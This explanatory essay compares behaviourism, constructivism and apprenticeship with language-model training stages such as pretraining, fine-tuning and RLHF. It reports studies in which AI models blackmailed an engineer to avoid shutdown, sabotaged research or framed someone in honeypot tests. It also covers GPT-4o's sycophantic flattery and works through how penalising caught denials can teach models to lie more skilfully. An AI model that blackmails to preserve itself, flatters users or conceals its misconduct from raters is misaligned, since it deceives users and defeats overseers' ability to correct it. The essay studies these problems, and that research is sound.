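# Do theories of teaching help in shaping the values of language models?

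## Theories of teaching, stages of model training, and how to test a comparison between them

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The companies that develop these models want them to have good values as well as write fluently. A model's values are the stable tendencies in what it chooses and recommends across many situations, including situations unlike those in its training. A model that refuses one particular fraud because its training data contained a thousand refusals of it does not yet have honest values in this sense.

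People who train models often borrow ideas from education, such as rewarding good behaviour, explaining reasons, learning from a master, ordering lessons and forming character. Each idea rests on a claim about how children and students learn. Some of these claims may be wrong about people, and even those that are right may not hold for a program that learns by adjusting billions of numbers.

Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse blackmail. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, published a study that placed models from across the industry in invented dilemmas, and some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In one scenario, a model that handles an organisation's email reads there that an engineer named Kyle is about to wipe the system and that he is having an affair. This is a honeypot test, in which researchers invent a situation where misconduct would help the model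 reach its goal and see whether it misbehaves.

The developer can reward the model each time it refuses to blackmail someone, have it copy examples of refusals, or train it on an explanation of why blackmail is wrong. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared copying with and without reasons. They started from Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over honeypot tests about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced misconduct only to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also talked through the ethics of its decision, misconduct fell to about 3%. They mostly used examples rather than rewards because examples are quicker to experiment with, but they report similar effects when the same scenarios are used with rewards.

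Many teachers would find this unsurprising, since a pupil who knows the reason for a rule can apply it to a case that nobody mentioned. But the results also fit a statistical account, in which the model does what its training text and rewards made likely in similar contexts. The better transcripts contained more writing about ethics just before the decision, the model learned to produce such writing, and blackmail seldom follows text that has just set out the case against it. This account competes with any educational explanation and is hard to beat because it stays so close to how the training works. An educational theory is useful only if it leads to a correct conclusion that someone using the statistical account would have missed.

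Most of the interesting disagreements are about generalisation, or how training on some situations changes behaviour in others. Education researchers call this transfer.

### Three theories of teaching

Behaviourism is the view that teaching works by rewarding and punishing observable behaviour. Watson (1913) wrote its founding statement, *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*. He argued that psychology should aim to predict and control behaviour, that introspection is not an essential part of its methods, and that no line divides humans from animals. Edward Thorndike had published the basic rule two years earlier. Under his Law of Effect (reprinted in Appalachian State University's *Thorndike's Law of Effect*), an animal grows more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if satisfaction closely follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. The stronger the satisfaction or discomfort,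 the bigger the change. B. F. Skinner later applied the rule to schools. The extracts from his 1968 book in New Learning Online's *Skinner’s Behaviourism* start with a hungry rat that gets food by pressing a lever and go on to define teaching as "the arrangement of contingencies of reinforcement under which students learn." Suppose a pupil has copied her homework from a friend. A behaviourist teacher who wants honesty would thank her promptly if she owned up and make the consequences milder than if she had been caught, without considering her private opinion of honesty.

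Constructivism is the view that learners build understanding by connecting new information to what they already know, rather than simply receiving it, so two pupils can learn different things from the same lesson. CSUN's *Constructivism* traces the school to two developmental psychologists, Jean Piaget, who studied how children's thinking develops, and Lev Vygotsky, who stressed its social side. A constructivist teacher with the same copied homework would start by asking the class what a lie is. Some pupils will answer that a lie is a false sentence, which would mean the girl didn't lie, because she handed in the page without saying anything. The teacher can then raise harder cases (a surprise party, a true statement meant to mislead, a name written at the top of someone else's work) until the pupils have revised their idea of honesty to cover deception without false sentences.

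Apprenticeship is an ancient practice in which a learner watches a skilled person, practises under correction, and gradually works alone. *Cognitive Apprenticeship* (Collins, Brown and Holum, 1991) adapts it for schools. The teacher demonstrates the task (modelling), supports the learner's first attempts (scaffolding), gradually withdraws the support (fading), and oversees the whole process with hints, feedback and well-chosen tasks (coaching). Unlike a tailor's sewing, a good reader's thinking can't be watched, so the paper recommends that teachers think out loud. Its examples come from reading, writing and mathematics, and applying the method to honesty takes some extrapolation. For example, a teacher who finds that she has added up a test wrongly in a pupil's favour could say aloud that it would be easier to leave the mark alone, and explain why she is going to change it. Her pupils could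 later write up a failed science experiment, at first with her help and then without it.

A teacher could do all of this in one week, but the theories give the developer with the blackmail problem different advice. A behaviourist would tell her to reward refusals promptly and in as many settings as she can. A constructivist would want to know what the model has already learned about machines facing shutdown, because any new lesson has to build on that. An advocate of apprenticeship would show the model worked examples of decisions, including the reasoning, and then correct the model's own attempts.

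### How developers train a model

A language model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn the text so far into a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Every stage of training adjusts these weights, but the stages differ in what text the model works on and in what counts as doing better.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection. For each prediction, the computer calculates a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is 1/2 and about 4.6 when *p* is 1/100. The computer then shifts the model's weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this for trillions of fragments. Nearly all of the model's abilities form during this stage,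 including its knowledge of grammar and facts and its ability to write in the voice of almost anyone. A persona is a character that a language model can portray. The helpful assistant that users talk to is one persona among many, and pretraining alone does not make it the usual one.

What a model learns in pretraining can affect its behavior long afterwards. Kutasov and colleagues believe the blackmail arose largely because safety training had left a gap, where the model acted as pretraining had taught it to expect an AI to act in a dramatic story. Part of their evidence comes from a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Misconduct was already quite high when the AI was named Claude, and it rose sharply when they replaced that name with others picked at random.

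Midtraining is a shorter stage of text prediction on selected documents, after the bulk of pretraining and before developers train the model as an assistant. The penalty is the same as in pretraining, and only the documents change. Developers often use synthetic documents, which are machine-written articles, stories and memos. A developer who worries about what a model learns about AIs from internet text can use this stage to add other material on the subject. Training adjusts the weights so that continuations in line with the new documents become more likely, as if their content were part of the ordinary background.

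Supervised fine-tuning is further training on example conversations that the model learns to reproduce. The model is still learning to predict text, but developers usually penalize only its errors on the assistant's side of the conversation. It learns comparatively few new facts. Its default response to a question changes to an assistant's answer, whereas a freshly pretrained model might continue with more questions. The 10,000 transcripts in the blackmail experiment were used for this kind of training.

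Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that score well under a model of human preferences. People compare pairs of answers and say which they like better, and a separate preference model learns to score answers in a way that reproduces these choices. In the usual formulation, if one answer scores one point higher than another, a person would choose it about 73% of the time. With a two-point difference, the figure is about 88%. The language model then writes answers, the preference model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. Nobody shows the model a correct answer at this stage, so training can only change the probabilities of answers the model could already produce.

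Two weaknesses of RLHF show up in the blackmail case. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, the great majority of the data meant to make them helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat, with no examples of the model acting through tools such as email. Good conduct in chat did not reliably carry over to tool use. The preference model's scores were also a poor guide to conduct in this sort of situation. When Kutasov and colleagues used them to select transcripts for fine-tuning, they got worse results than when they only removed transcripts in which the assistant misbehaved, which had itself produced modest results.

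Character training aims to give a model a consistent set of traits and values, not only rules for particular cases. It builds on the other stages, but it is more a purpose than a separate technique, and it can use documents, example conversations and rewards. It usually starts from a constitution or model spec, which is a developer's written description of how its model should behave and why. Anthropic, for instance, trains on documents about its constitution, then on conversations in which the assistant answers hard questions in line with it, then on a varied set of reinforcement learning tasks. If character training works, the model's default persona becomes steadier and stays recognisably the same in situations that the written description doesn't cover.

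### Turing's child machine

The comparison with schooling is older than any working language model. Turing (1950) introduced what people now call the Turing test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where he also asked how to build a machine that could pass it. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that about sixty people working steadily at that pace for fifty years might finish the job, if they discarded nothing. As a faster method, he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and "lots of blank sheets", and he assumed that teaching the program would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

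Turing included rewards and punishments in this education. He defined a punishment signal as one that makes the events leading up to it unlikely to recur, and a reward signal as one that makes the events leading up to it more likely to recur. He noted that these definitions presuppose no feelings in the machine. Thorndike's law, by contrast, depends on the animal's satisfaction. Turing's definitions describe RLHF fairly well.

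Turing also thought that rewards could be only part of the teaching. Each reward or punishment answers one yes-or-no question, so a teacher with no other way to communicate can convey at most one bit of information with each. His example was a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, as in Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no". It takes close to five yes-or-no questions to identify one letter of the alphabet, so a pupil who knew nothing of English would need about 4,700 of them for a text of a thousand letters.

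Turing's remedy was to add "unemotional" channels of communication. The teacher first uses rewards and punishments to get the machine to obey orders in some language. After that, the teacher can give orders and needs far fewer punishments. Turing taught one child machine a few things himself, but he said his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

Today's developers run the programme in a different order. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) points out that a modern model first acquires broad abilities from text, and that most of the work on its behaviour comes later, through fine-tuning and RLHF. The model is therefore no longer Turing's blank notebook when it receives its first reward. Some researchers want to "raise" models instead, with values present from the first day of training. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has long objected that upbringing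 works on children only because their brains come prepared for it. Drechsler and Plump also highlight Turing's remark that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it, which is still true seventy-six years later.

### What makes one comparison better than another

Turing offered the child machine as a suggestion for research. Analogies have served science well as suggestions, but they are much less reliable as evidence. In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse worked out a vocabulary for telling the useful parts of an analogy from the rest, partly with terms from John Maynard Keynes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* explains it by comparing a gas to a swarm of billiard balls. The positive analogy consists of the properties that balls and gas molecules share, such as mass, and the negative analogy consists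 of those they do not share, such as colour. The neutral analogy consists of the properties that nobody has yet sorted into either group. New hypotheses come from this group, because researchers can investigate whether each property is shared.

Rewarding a child and rewarding a model can be set out in the same way.

| A child whom a teacher rewards | A language model in RLHF | Part of the analogy |
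|---|---|---|
| Rewarded acts tend to become more frequent | High-scoring answers become more probable | Positive |
| The child notices the praise, and may enjoy it, resent it or fish for more | The score changes the weights and normally appears nowhere in the text the model works on | Negative |
| What the child learns depends on what the child thinks the reward was for | Experiments have to show whether anything similar holds | Neutral |

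Hesse's work gives good reasons not to judge the comparison by adding up the rows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that she distinguished the horizontal relations in such a table (this feature of the child resembles that feature of the model) from the vertical ones (this feature of the child brings about that other feature of the child). An analogy supports a conclusion through the vertical relations. The entry gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Among swans, "has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with" does among line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but nobody expects congruent line segments to do so, because the shared rules have nothing to do with flocking.

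Hesse therefore required that the shared features be causally connected to the feature being inferred, and that no essential part of the original already be known to fail in the new case. Physicists once built a theory of heat on an analogy with a flowing fluid. A fluid is conserved as it flows, so when heat turned out not to be conserved, the analogy became unacceptable by Hesse's standard, however many likenesses remained. Other philosophers find her conditions too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity. He knew of no causal link between any of them and a thirteenth, attraction to pointed metal, but still made a good guess that lightning would have that one too. He wrote "Let the experiment be made" rather than asking anyone to accept the guess because of the list.

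In that spirit, comparisons between teaching people and training models fall into four grades.

A loose comparison helps a reader picture something, but no conclusions follow from it. In *Raising an AI Teenager*, Stinson remarks that people speak of "training" models and never of "teaching" them, and likens the process to an old-fashioned schoolroom where a wrong answer brings a rap on the knuckles. The image is vivid and makes a fair point about how narrow a model's contact with the world is, but a developer could not use it to predict how a model will behave.

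A heuristic works if it leads people to try something that helps, even if it is wrong about why it helps. For many years, some nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms as tiny tuning forks and searched the light from glowing gases for the patterns that a vibrating fork would make. The comparison guided their research, but the true explanation came later from quantum theory and had nothing to do with tuning forks.

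A tested prediction is a result that an educational theory implies, that the statistical account does not obviously imply, and that a controlled experiment has checked. This grade is much stricter than the previous one, because an experiment that contradicts the prediction counts against the comparison.

A shared mechanism means that the same process produces the result in the person and in the model. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and inferred that the moon had mountains. The inference was sound because light and shadow work the same way there as on earth. Two processes can obey laws of identical form without sharing a mechanism, as electric current in a wire and water in a pipe do. Similarly, Thorndike's law and the arithmetic of RLHF can both describe rewarded responses becoming more likely, even if no common process underlies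 the two.

### Three checks, and a trial run on praise

Asking the same three questions about every comparison helps to place it among these grades. First, does the claim hold for people? A teaching method that fails in classrooms might still suit a model, but we couldn't credit education for that. Second, does the claim predict something that the statistical account does not? Third, did the experiment include a comparison condition, meaning a second model given the same treatment except for the one ingredient being tested?

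The blackmail experiment does fairly well on the last of these checks. Both sets of transcripts showed an assistant resisting temptation, so the refusals alone cannot explain the gap between 15% and 3%. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some of the measurements with every dataset cut to 8,000 transcripts, so the quantity of data is unlikely to explain the gap either. They also used models whose pretraining had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail study, so the pretraining data could not have included accounts of the test. The experiment is more open to dispute on the second check, because the transcripts with reasons also differ from the others simply as text.

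Skipping the checks can let a misleading comparison become entrenched. According to the encyclopedia's entry on analogy, this can happen because researchers who rely on the comparison start to produce data that fit it. A team convinced that its model is a pupil, for example, will tend to design lessons, grade them as lessons, and find that the model has learned.

Even a claim as simple as "praise works" can't be tested until we specify what is being praised, what praise is being compared with, and when the effect is measured. A usable version would be that pupils become more honest if a teacher praises them for owning up, including in situations where no one is offering praise.

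Skinner's extracts do not establish this for people. He argues from a rat and a food dispenser to the design of schools, and the extracts include no trial in which some children got praise and others did not. Thorndike's law cannot be applied either until someone knows that praise is satisfying, and a fourteen-year-old whom a teacher praises for honesty in front of his friends may feel uncomfortable instead. Whether praise is a reward has to be found out for each child. The question does not arise for a model, because its score is a reward by definition. The first check therefore requires classroom trials that begin with equally honest pupils and measure their honesty well away from the teacher who gave the praise.

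For the second check, the claim has to be divided into two parts. The first is that praised behaviour becomes more common in situations like those where it was praised. For a model under RLHF, this is nearly a description of the procedure, which adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. A person who had never heard of Skinner would predict the same. The second part, about situations where no praise is offered, has more content, but "honesty will spread" is still too vague, because the statistical account also predicts some spread to similar contexts. A believer in praise would have to name an unlike situation beforehand. She might predict, for example, that a model rewarded for admitting mistakes in the code it writes will also admit ignorance when a patient asks about a drug, and will do so more than a model trained only to copy the same admissions.

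Testing that prediction requires three copies of the model. The first gets high scores for admitting errors in code. The second learns the same admissions from example conversations. The third, the comparison condition, works through the same coding questions but gets high scores for something irrelevant, such as tidy formatting. All three then answer the medical questions, and someone who doesn't know which copy wrote which answer judges them. Without the third copy, researchers could greatly overestimate the effect of praising admissions. Suppose candid answers about drugs rose from 60% to 80% in the copy rewarded for admissions, and from 60% to 75% in the one rewarded for formatting. Then 15 of the 20 points would come from additional training of any kind, leaving only five that praising admissions could explain.

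"Praise works" is currently a working heuristic for model training. The idea of rewarding good answers plausibly came from psychology, and doing so does change what models do. It is not yet a tested prediction, because the part that is clearly true of models follows from how RLHF works.

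## Reinforcement in classrooms and in RLHF

Training a dog for an afternoon is enough to learn most of the terms behaviourists use for teaching by consequences. Skinner's *How to Teach Animals* explains how to get a hungry dog to touch the handle of a low cupboard with its nose. The trainer starts by repeatedly sounding a toy noisemaker and tossing a scrap of food, until the dog turns at the sound and goes to the food. The noise has then become a reinforcer, which is anything that makes an animal more likely to repeat what it has just done. Food alone would arrive too late, because a delay of even one second destroys much of the effect.

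The trainer next makes the noise for any movement, then only when the dog turns towards the cupboard, then only when it moves nearer, and finally only when its nose approaches the handle. Psychologists use the term "shaping" for this gradual raising of the standard. Skinner expected a beginner to need no more than five minutes. If the trainer stops rewarding the act, the dog eventually stops doing it, which is called extinction. Punishment is a consequence that makes behaviour less likely, and Skinner's version was mild. When a pigeon learning to pick out diamonds pecked a club instead, the trainer turned off the light for half a minute.

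Schools use the same methods, through points, praise and time-outs, with modest results. *Efficacy of behavioral classroom programs in primary school* (Veenman, Luman and Oosterlaan, 2018) pooled nineteen randomised trials with 18,094 children. Disruptive behaviour fell by 0.20 standard deviations in teachers' ratings, and time on task rose by 0.39 when observers measured it. An effect of 0.20 means that the average child in a programme behaved better than about 58% of the children outside it, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Earlier reviews had reported effects above 3, but from studies of single pupils with no comparison group. Longer programmes reduced disruptive behaviour less, although Veenman and colleagues had expected them to reduce it more.

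Conduct outside the rewarded setting matters more for values. Djamnezhad, Bergström and colleagues (2025), in *Classroom effects of a preventive behavioral management program*, randomly assigned five Swedish schools to usual practice or to the Good Behavior Game, in which teams of pupils lose a card when a member breaks a rule and win if they have any left. The estimates suggested that classroom conduct improved over the year, but they were imprecise. The researchers had also predicted better conduct in the schools' common areas by the end of the year, but they found no improvement there. Similarly, Anthropic found that good conduct in chat did not reliably carry over to tool use. Both results fit the view that training works best in situations like the ones it covered.

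### Learning from surprise

Thorndike's law leaves out what the animal expects. In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin showed that expectation matters, through a finding called blocking. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) places blocking at the centre of modern learning theory. An animal first learns thoroughly that one signal, such as a light, predicts an outcome. The experimenter then adds a second signal, such as a tone, and the same outcome follows the pair many times. The animal learns almost nothing about the tone, because the light has already made the outcome unsurprising.

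Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this into a formula in 1972. In a simplified form of the notation that Navarro, in *RW1972*, uses, it is:

ΔV = αβ(λ − E)

Here V is the strength of the association between one signal and the outcome, and ΔV is its change on a single trial. E is the sum of the strengths of all the signals present, so it measures how strongly the animal expects the outcome. λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support. The term in brackets is the prediction error, and α and β set the speed of learning.

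Suppose αβ is 0.3 and λ is 1. A new light gains 0.3 in associative strength on the first trial, 0.21 on the second and about 0.15 on the third, as the surprise decreases. Once the light has reached 1, a tone presented with it gains 0.3 × (1 − 1) = 0. If the experimenter then doubles the food, λ rises to 2, the surprise returns and the tone starts to gain strength. If the food stops, λ falls to 0, the error becomes negative and the association weakens, a process called extinction.

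The formula treats a trial as a single event and has no place for timing. In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended it into temporal-difference learning, in which the learner keeps an estimate V(t) of future reward at every moment and compares each estimate with the next:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

The reward arriving now is r(t), and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and juice worth 1 arrives one step after a bell. At first, the juice causes an error of 1. After training, the moment of the juice has a value of 1 and the bell has a value of 0.9, so the juice causes no error. The error now occurs when the bell arrives, because the animal cannot foresee the bell. If the juice does not come, the error is −1 at the moment it was due.

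In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported this pattern in monkeys. Between 55% and 80% of the midbrain dopamine neurons they recorded fired more at unexpected rewards and at signals of reward, did not react to fully expected rewards, and fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive. Later experimenters stimulated dopamine neurons in rats, which then learned about a signal that blocking would otherwise have kept them from learning about. Programs that used temporal-difference learning reached master level at backgammon. The case for a shared mechanism is stronger here than in any other comparison between animal learning and machine learning.

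Even this case is disputed. Dudhabhate and Costa list findings that the theory cannot easily explain, including dopamine's role in learning without any reward, and they expect the field either to improve the framework substantially or to abandon it. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave mice a tone followed by sugar water, either about once a minute or about once every ten minutes. Mice on the fast schedule needed 94 pairings to learn the connection, while mice on the slow one needed about nine, so both groups took about the same total time. On the usual assumption that each pairing teaches a fixed amount, the mice on the fast schedule should have learned in about a tenth of the time.

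The shared word "reward" makes the link to RLHF look closer than it is. Whether a rat learns at all depends on what it expects. Many RLHF systems also train a second network to predict an answer's score, and then adjust the language model according to the gap between the actual and predicted scores. But subtracting the prediction only makes the adjustment less noisy, without changing its average direction. With enough samples, engineers could drop the prediction and get much the same model.

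### The arithmetic of RLHF

In RLHF, developers usually fit the preference model's scores, r, to people's choices with a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer would change nothing.

In the usual formulation, training on these scores then looks for the probabilities p(y) that make this quantity as large as possible:

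average reward − β × Σ p(y) log(p(y)/p₀(y))

Here p₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gave to answer y. The sum is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the model has not changed and grows as the model moves away from its starting point, and β sets the price of moving. With some rearrangement, the whole expression becomes a constant minus β times the divergence between p and one particular set of probabilities. A divergence is never negative, so the best choice is to match that set exactly:

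p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a user asks a model about a mistake it made in some code. The model denies the mistake 90% of the time and admits it 10% of the time. Denials score 0, admissions score 1, and β is 0.5. The weight of a denial stays at 0.9, and the weight of an admission becomes 0.1 × exp(2), or about 0.74. Dividing by the total of 1.64 gives admissions a probability of about 45%.

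| Chance of an admission | Average reward | Penalty for moving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the starting model) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 45% (the optimum) | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.15 | −0.15 |

So the perfectly trained model still denies its mistakes more than half the time, even though the preference model always scores admissions higher. Setting β to 0.1 would raise the rate of admissions above 99.9%, but it would amplify flaws in the scores just as strongly.

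The starting probability multiplies everything else in the formula. With the same reward and the same β, an answer that the model gives once in a million tries rises to only about seven in a million, and an answer that starts at zero probability stays there whatever the reward. The limit is stricter in practice, because training scores only the answers that the model actually writes. Reinforcement therefore reweights behaviour that the model already produces, so a developer who wants admissions has to make sure that earlier training has led the model to produce some.

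Skinner described the pigeon in much the same terms. He wrote, in a passage quoted on the Swiss university EPFL's page about shaping, that withholding food until the bird moves towards the right spot "alters the general distribution of behavior". New behaviour appears because each shift makes some rarer behaviour more likely. Suppose a good answer needs two unusual steps in a row, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance. The full answer turns up once in a million tries. If training first rewards the opening step until it is routine, the full answer turns up once in a thousand tries, often enough to reward directly. A dog trainer keeps raising the standard in this way, whereas a preference model normally stays fixed until developers collect new comparisons.

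### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Rewards for intermediate steps can backfire. A teacher who gives a sticker for every admitted mistake gives pupils a reason to make mistakes, since a pupil who gets everything right earns no stickers.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999 which bonuses avoid this. Let Φ(s) be any score for how promising a situation s is. The bonus for moving from s to a new situation s′ should then be:

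F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that a bonus of this form never changes which course of action is best, whatever scores Φ contains. The learner gains each situation's score on entering it and loses that score on leaving, so over a whole path all the scores cancel except that of the starting point, which no action can affect. They also proved that a bonus of any other form changes the best course of action in at least one task.

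For the stickers, suppose Φ is 0 for correct work and admitted mistakes, and −1 for a hidden mistake. Ignoring the discount γ, a pupil then loses one sticker by making a mistake and gets it back by admitting it, so she has a reason to admit mistakes but not to make them on purpose. The theorem concerns the best possible behaviour under a reward, which an actual learner may not reach. It also preserves the original reward exactly, including any error the teacher made in choosing it.

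### What was rewarded and what was meant

Skinner's essay ends with a mother who makes such an error. She is busy and ignores her child's quiet requests but answers when the child raises its voice, so the child gets louder. She gets used to the new volume and then responds only to even louder requests. Skinner remarks that she behaves as if someone had assigned her to teach the child to be annoying. The general prediction is that models will learn what their trainers reward, even where it differs from what the trainers meant.

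In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI started to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one of several changes in the update was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had already admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and called the resulting answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

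The checks before release had much the same flaw as the reward. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But a model that has learned to collect thumbs-up will do well in a trial that measures success partly by them. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

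The problem extended beyond one update. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in October 2025 that eleven leading models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Participants in their experiments rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the flattering model again, so training on people's ratings would keep rewarding flattery.

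Ratings can mislead even when raters don't enjoy flattery. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix people's final goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. A patient who wants to get well may give confident advice a thumbs-up because she believes such advice is usually right. Training then rewards confidence, whether or not the advice helps her get well.

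The behaviourist prediction came true, but this is little evidence that theories of teaching help. Anyone who had read the RLHF formula would have made the same prediction, and OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode was not a controlled experiment. Skinner's story makes a more distinctive claim, that the parent's standard drifts as she gets used to the noise. If the same happened with chatbots, users who kept rating new versions would need increasingly strong flattery to press the thumbs-up, and the model would learn to produce it. Developers could test this by retraining a model several times on fresh ratings from the same people.

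### Does a trained model pursue reward?

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly pursue[s] human approval". Taken literally, this would mean that approval is the model's goal. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning does not generally work this way. On his view, reward changes the model during training by strengthening whatever process led to the rewarded act. When a model gets a high score for admitting a coding mistake, the score strengthens the process behind the admission, which was probably noticing the mistake and describing it. The score does not automatically install a desire for high scores, just as a child who has learned to enjoy pizza need not care about the chemistry of his own brain. A model that really sought reward would rather get a high score without doing the task than do the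 task and get no score.

*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, discusses the writer gwern's objection that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize for reward. For instance, programs that plan ahead can compare possible futures and choose the one with the highest predicted reward. Turner had limited his claim to methods without such planning, which include the ones commonly used in RLHF. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but for a different reason. Before reinforcement starts, a language model trains on a lot of text about reward and about AIs that seek it. If it already reasons about how to get a high score, training can strengthen that reasoning.

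The two views imply different behavior in a flattering model. If flattery is a habit that training strengthened, the model should keep flattering a user who has said that she gives high ratings only to harsh criticism. If the model flatters to win approval, it should turn harsh. Psychologists run a similar test on rats by making the food unappealing and watching whether the rat still presses the lever. The result would be harder to interpret in a language model, which might turn harsh because it took the user's statement as a request.

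A related dispute is over whether training resembles evolution. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare it to natural selection, which favoured humans who reproduced but produced humans who use contraception. They conclude that a trained model may likewise have goals that differ from what its training selected for. Some critics think selective breeding is a better comparison, because breeders choose both the conditions and the traits they want, and dogs are mostly friendly in the homes people bred them for.

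The RLHF formula has the same form as the arithmetic of breeding. If 10% of a herd is spotted and spotted animals leave 7.4 times as many offspring as the others, 45% of the next generation will be spotted. But a breeder has to wait for useful variants to appear by chance, while training calculates which small change to each weight would raise the reward. This gives developers finer control than a breeder has. That control does not resolve Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about unfamiliar conditions, since a dog's good behaviour at home is weak evidence of how it would behave if it had far more power than its owner.

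### Punishment and concealment

In the RLHF formula, punishing one response is equivalent to rewarding the alternative. Scoring denials −1 and admissions 0 has the same effect as scoring them 0 and 1, because only the difference between the scores matters. For children, punishment and reward can have very different effects.

The University of Toronto's *Harsh discipline fosters dishonesty in young children* (2011) reports psychologists Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee's study of three- and four-year-olds at two West African schools. The children lived in the same neighbourhood, but one school routinely beat and slapped pupils for small offences, while the other used time-outs and scolding. The researchers told each child not to peek at a toy, then left the room. Most children at both schools peeked. When the researchers asked them about it, nearly all the peekers from the punitive school lied,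 compared with just over half from the other school. The children from the punitive school were also better at keeping up the lie under further questioning.

The study did not randomly assign these children to their schools, so their families may have differed too. A later experiment by Talwar's team examined the threat of punishment itself. According to McGill University's *Punishing kids for lying just doesn't work*, the team left 372 children alone with a toy for one minute. A hidden camera showed that 251 peeked, and 167 of those then lied about it. Children who feared punishment were less likely to tell the truth than children who were asked to tell it either to please an adult or because it was right.

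Adults can punish only the lies they detect, and the same limit applies to people who rate a model's answers. Suppose a model that has broken a rule admits it 30% of the time, denies it clumsily 60% of the time and denies it skilfully 10% of the time, and raters catch only the clumsy denials. With β at 0.5 again, the formula gives these results:

| Response | At the start | Score of −1 for denials that raters catch | Score of 1 for admissions |
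|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 30% | 62% | 76% |
| Clumsy denial | 60% | 17% | 21% |
| Skilful denial | 10% | 21% | 3% |

The penalty doubles honest admissions, but it also doubles skilful denials, which now make up more than half of the remaining lies. Similarly, penalising the bad reasoning a model writes down can hide that reasoning without ending the misconduct. Rewarding admissions works better in this example because even a skilful denial cannot be mistaken for an admission. But it would bring back the problem with the stickers, because a model that never breaks the rule has nothing to admit and so cannot earn the reward.

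## What a learner takes a rewarded act to mean

Suppose two boys share their crayons and each gets a sticker. One shared because the teacher had promised a sticker, while the other got his as a surprise. The first may conclude that sharing is a way to get stickers, and the second that he is generous. Thorndike's law predicts the same learning in both cases, because the same satisfaction followed the same act.

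Attribution theory is the part of social psychology that studies how people explain behaviour, including their own. Fritz Heider laid its foundations in the 1950s, and Harold Kelley later added the discounting principle: people give less weight to one cause of an act when they can see another that would also explain it. If a child shares a toy after being promised a sticker, the sticker would explain the sharing, so there is less reason to credit generosity. Applied to teaching, the theory implies that the same act teaches different things depending on why the learner thinks it happened.

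It is less obvious that anything similar holds for a language model, which normally never sees its own scores. But its training text often contains a reason for an act, such as a user's request, and researchers can change that reason while keeping the act the same.

### Drawings, prizes and litter

In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett reported an experiment with 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some children a certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, they put the pens out during free play and watched. The children who had expected the award spent 8.6% of their time drawing, compared with 18.1% for those who got it as a surprise and 16.7% for those who got none. The certificate alone can't explain the gap, since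 both rewarded groups received it. Psychologists call it overjustification when an unnecessary outside reason for doing something weakens the learner's own reason for doing it.

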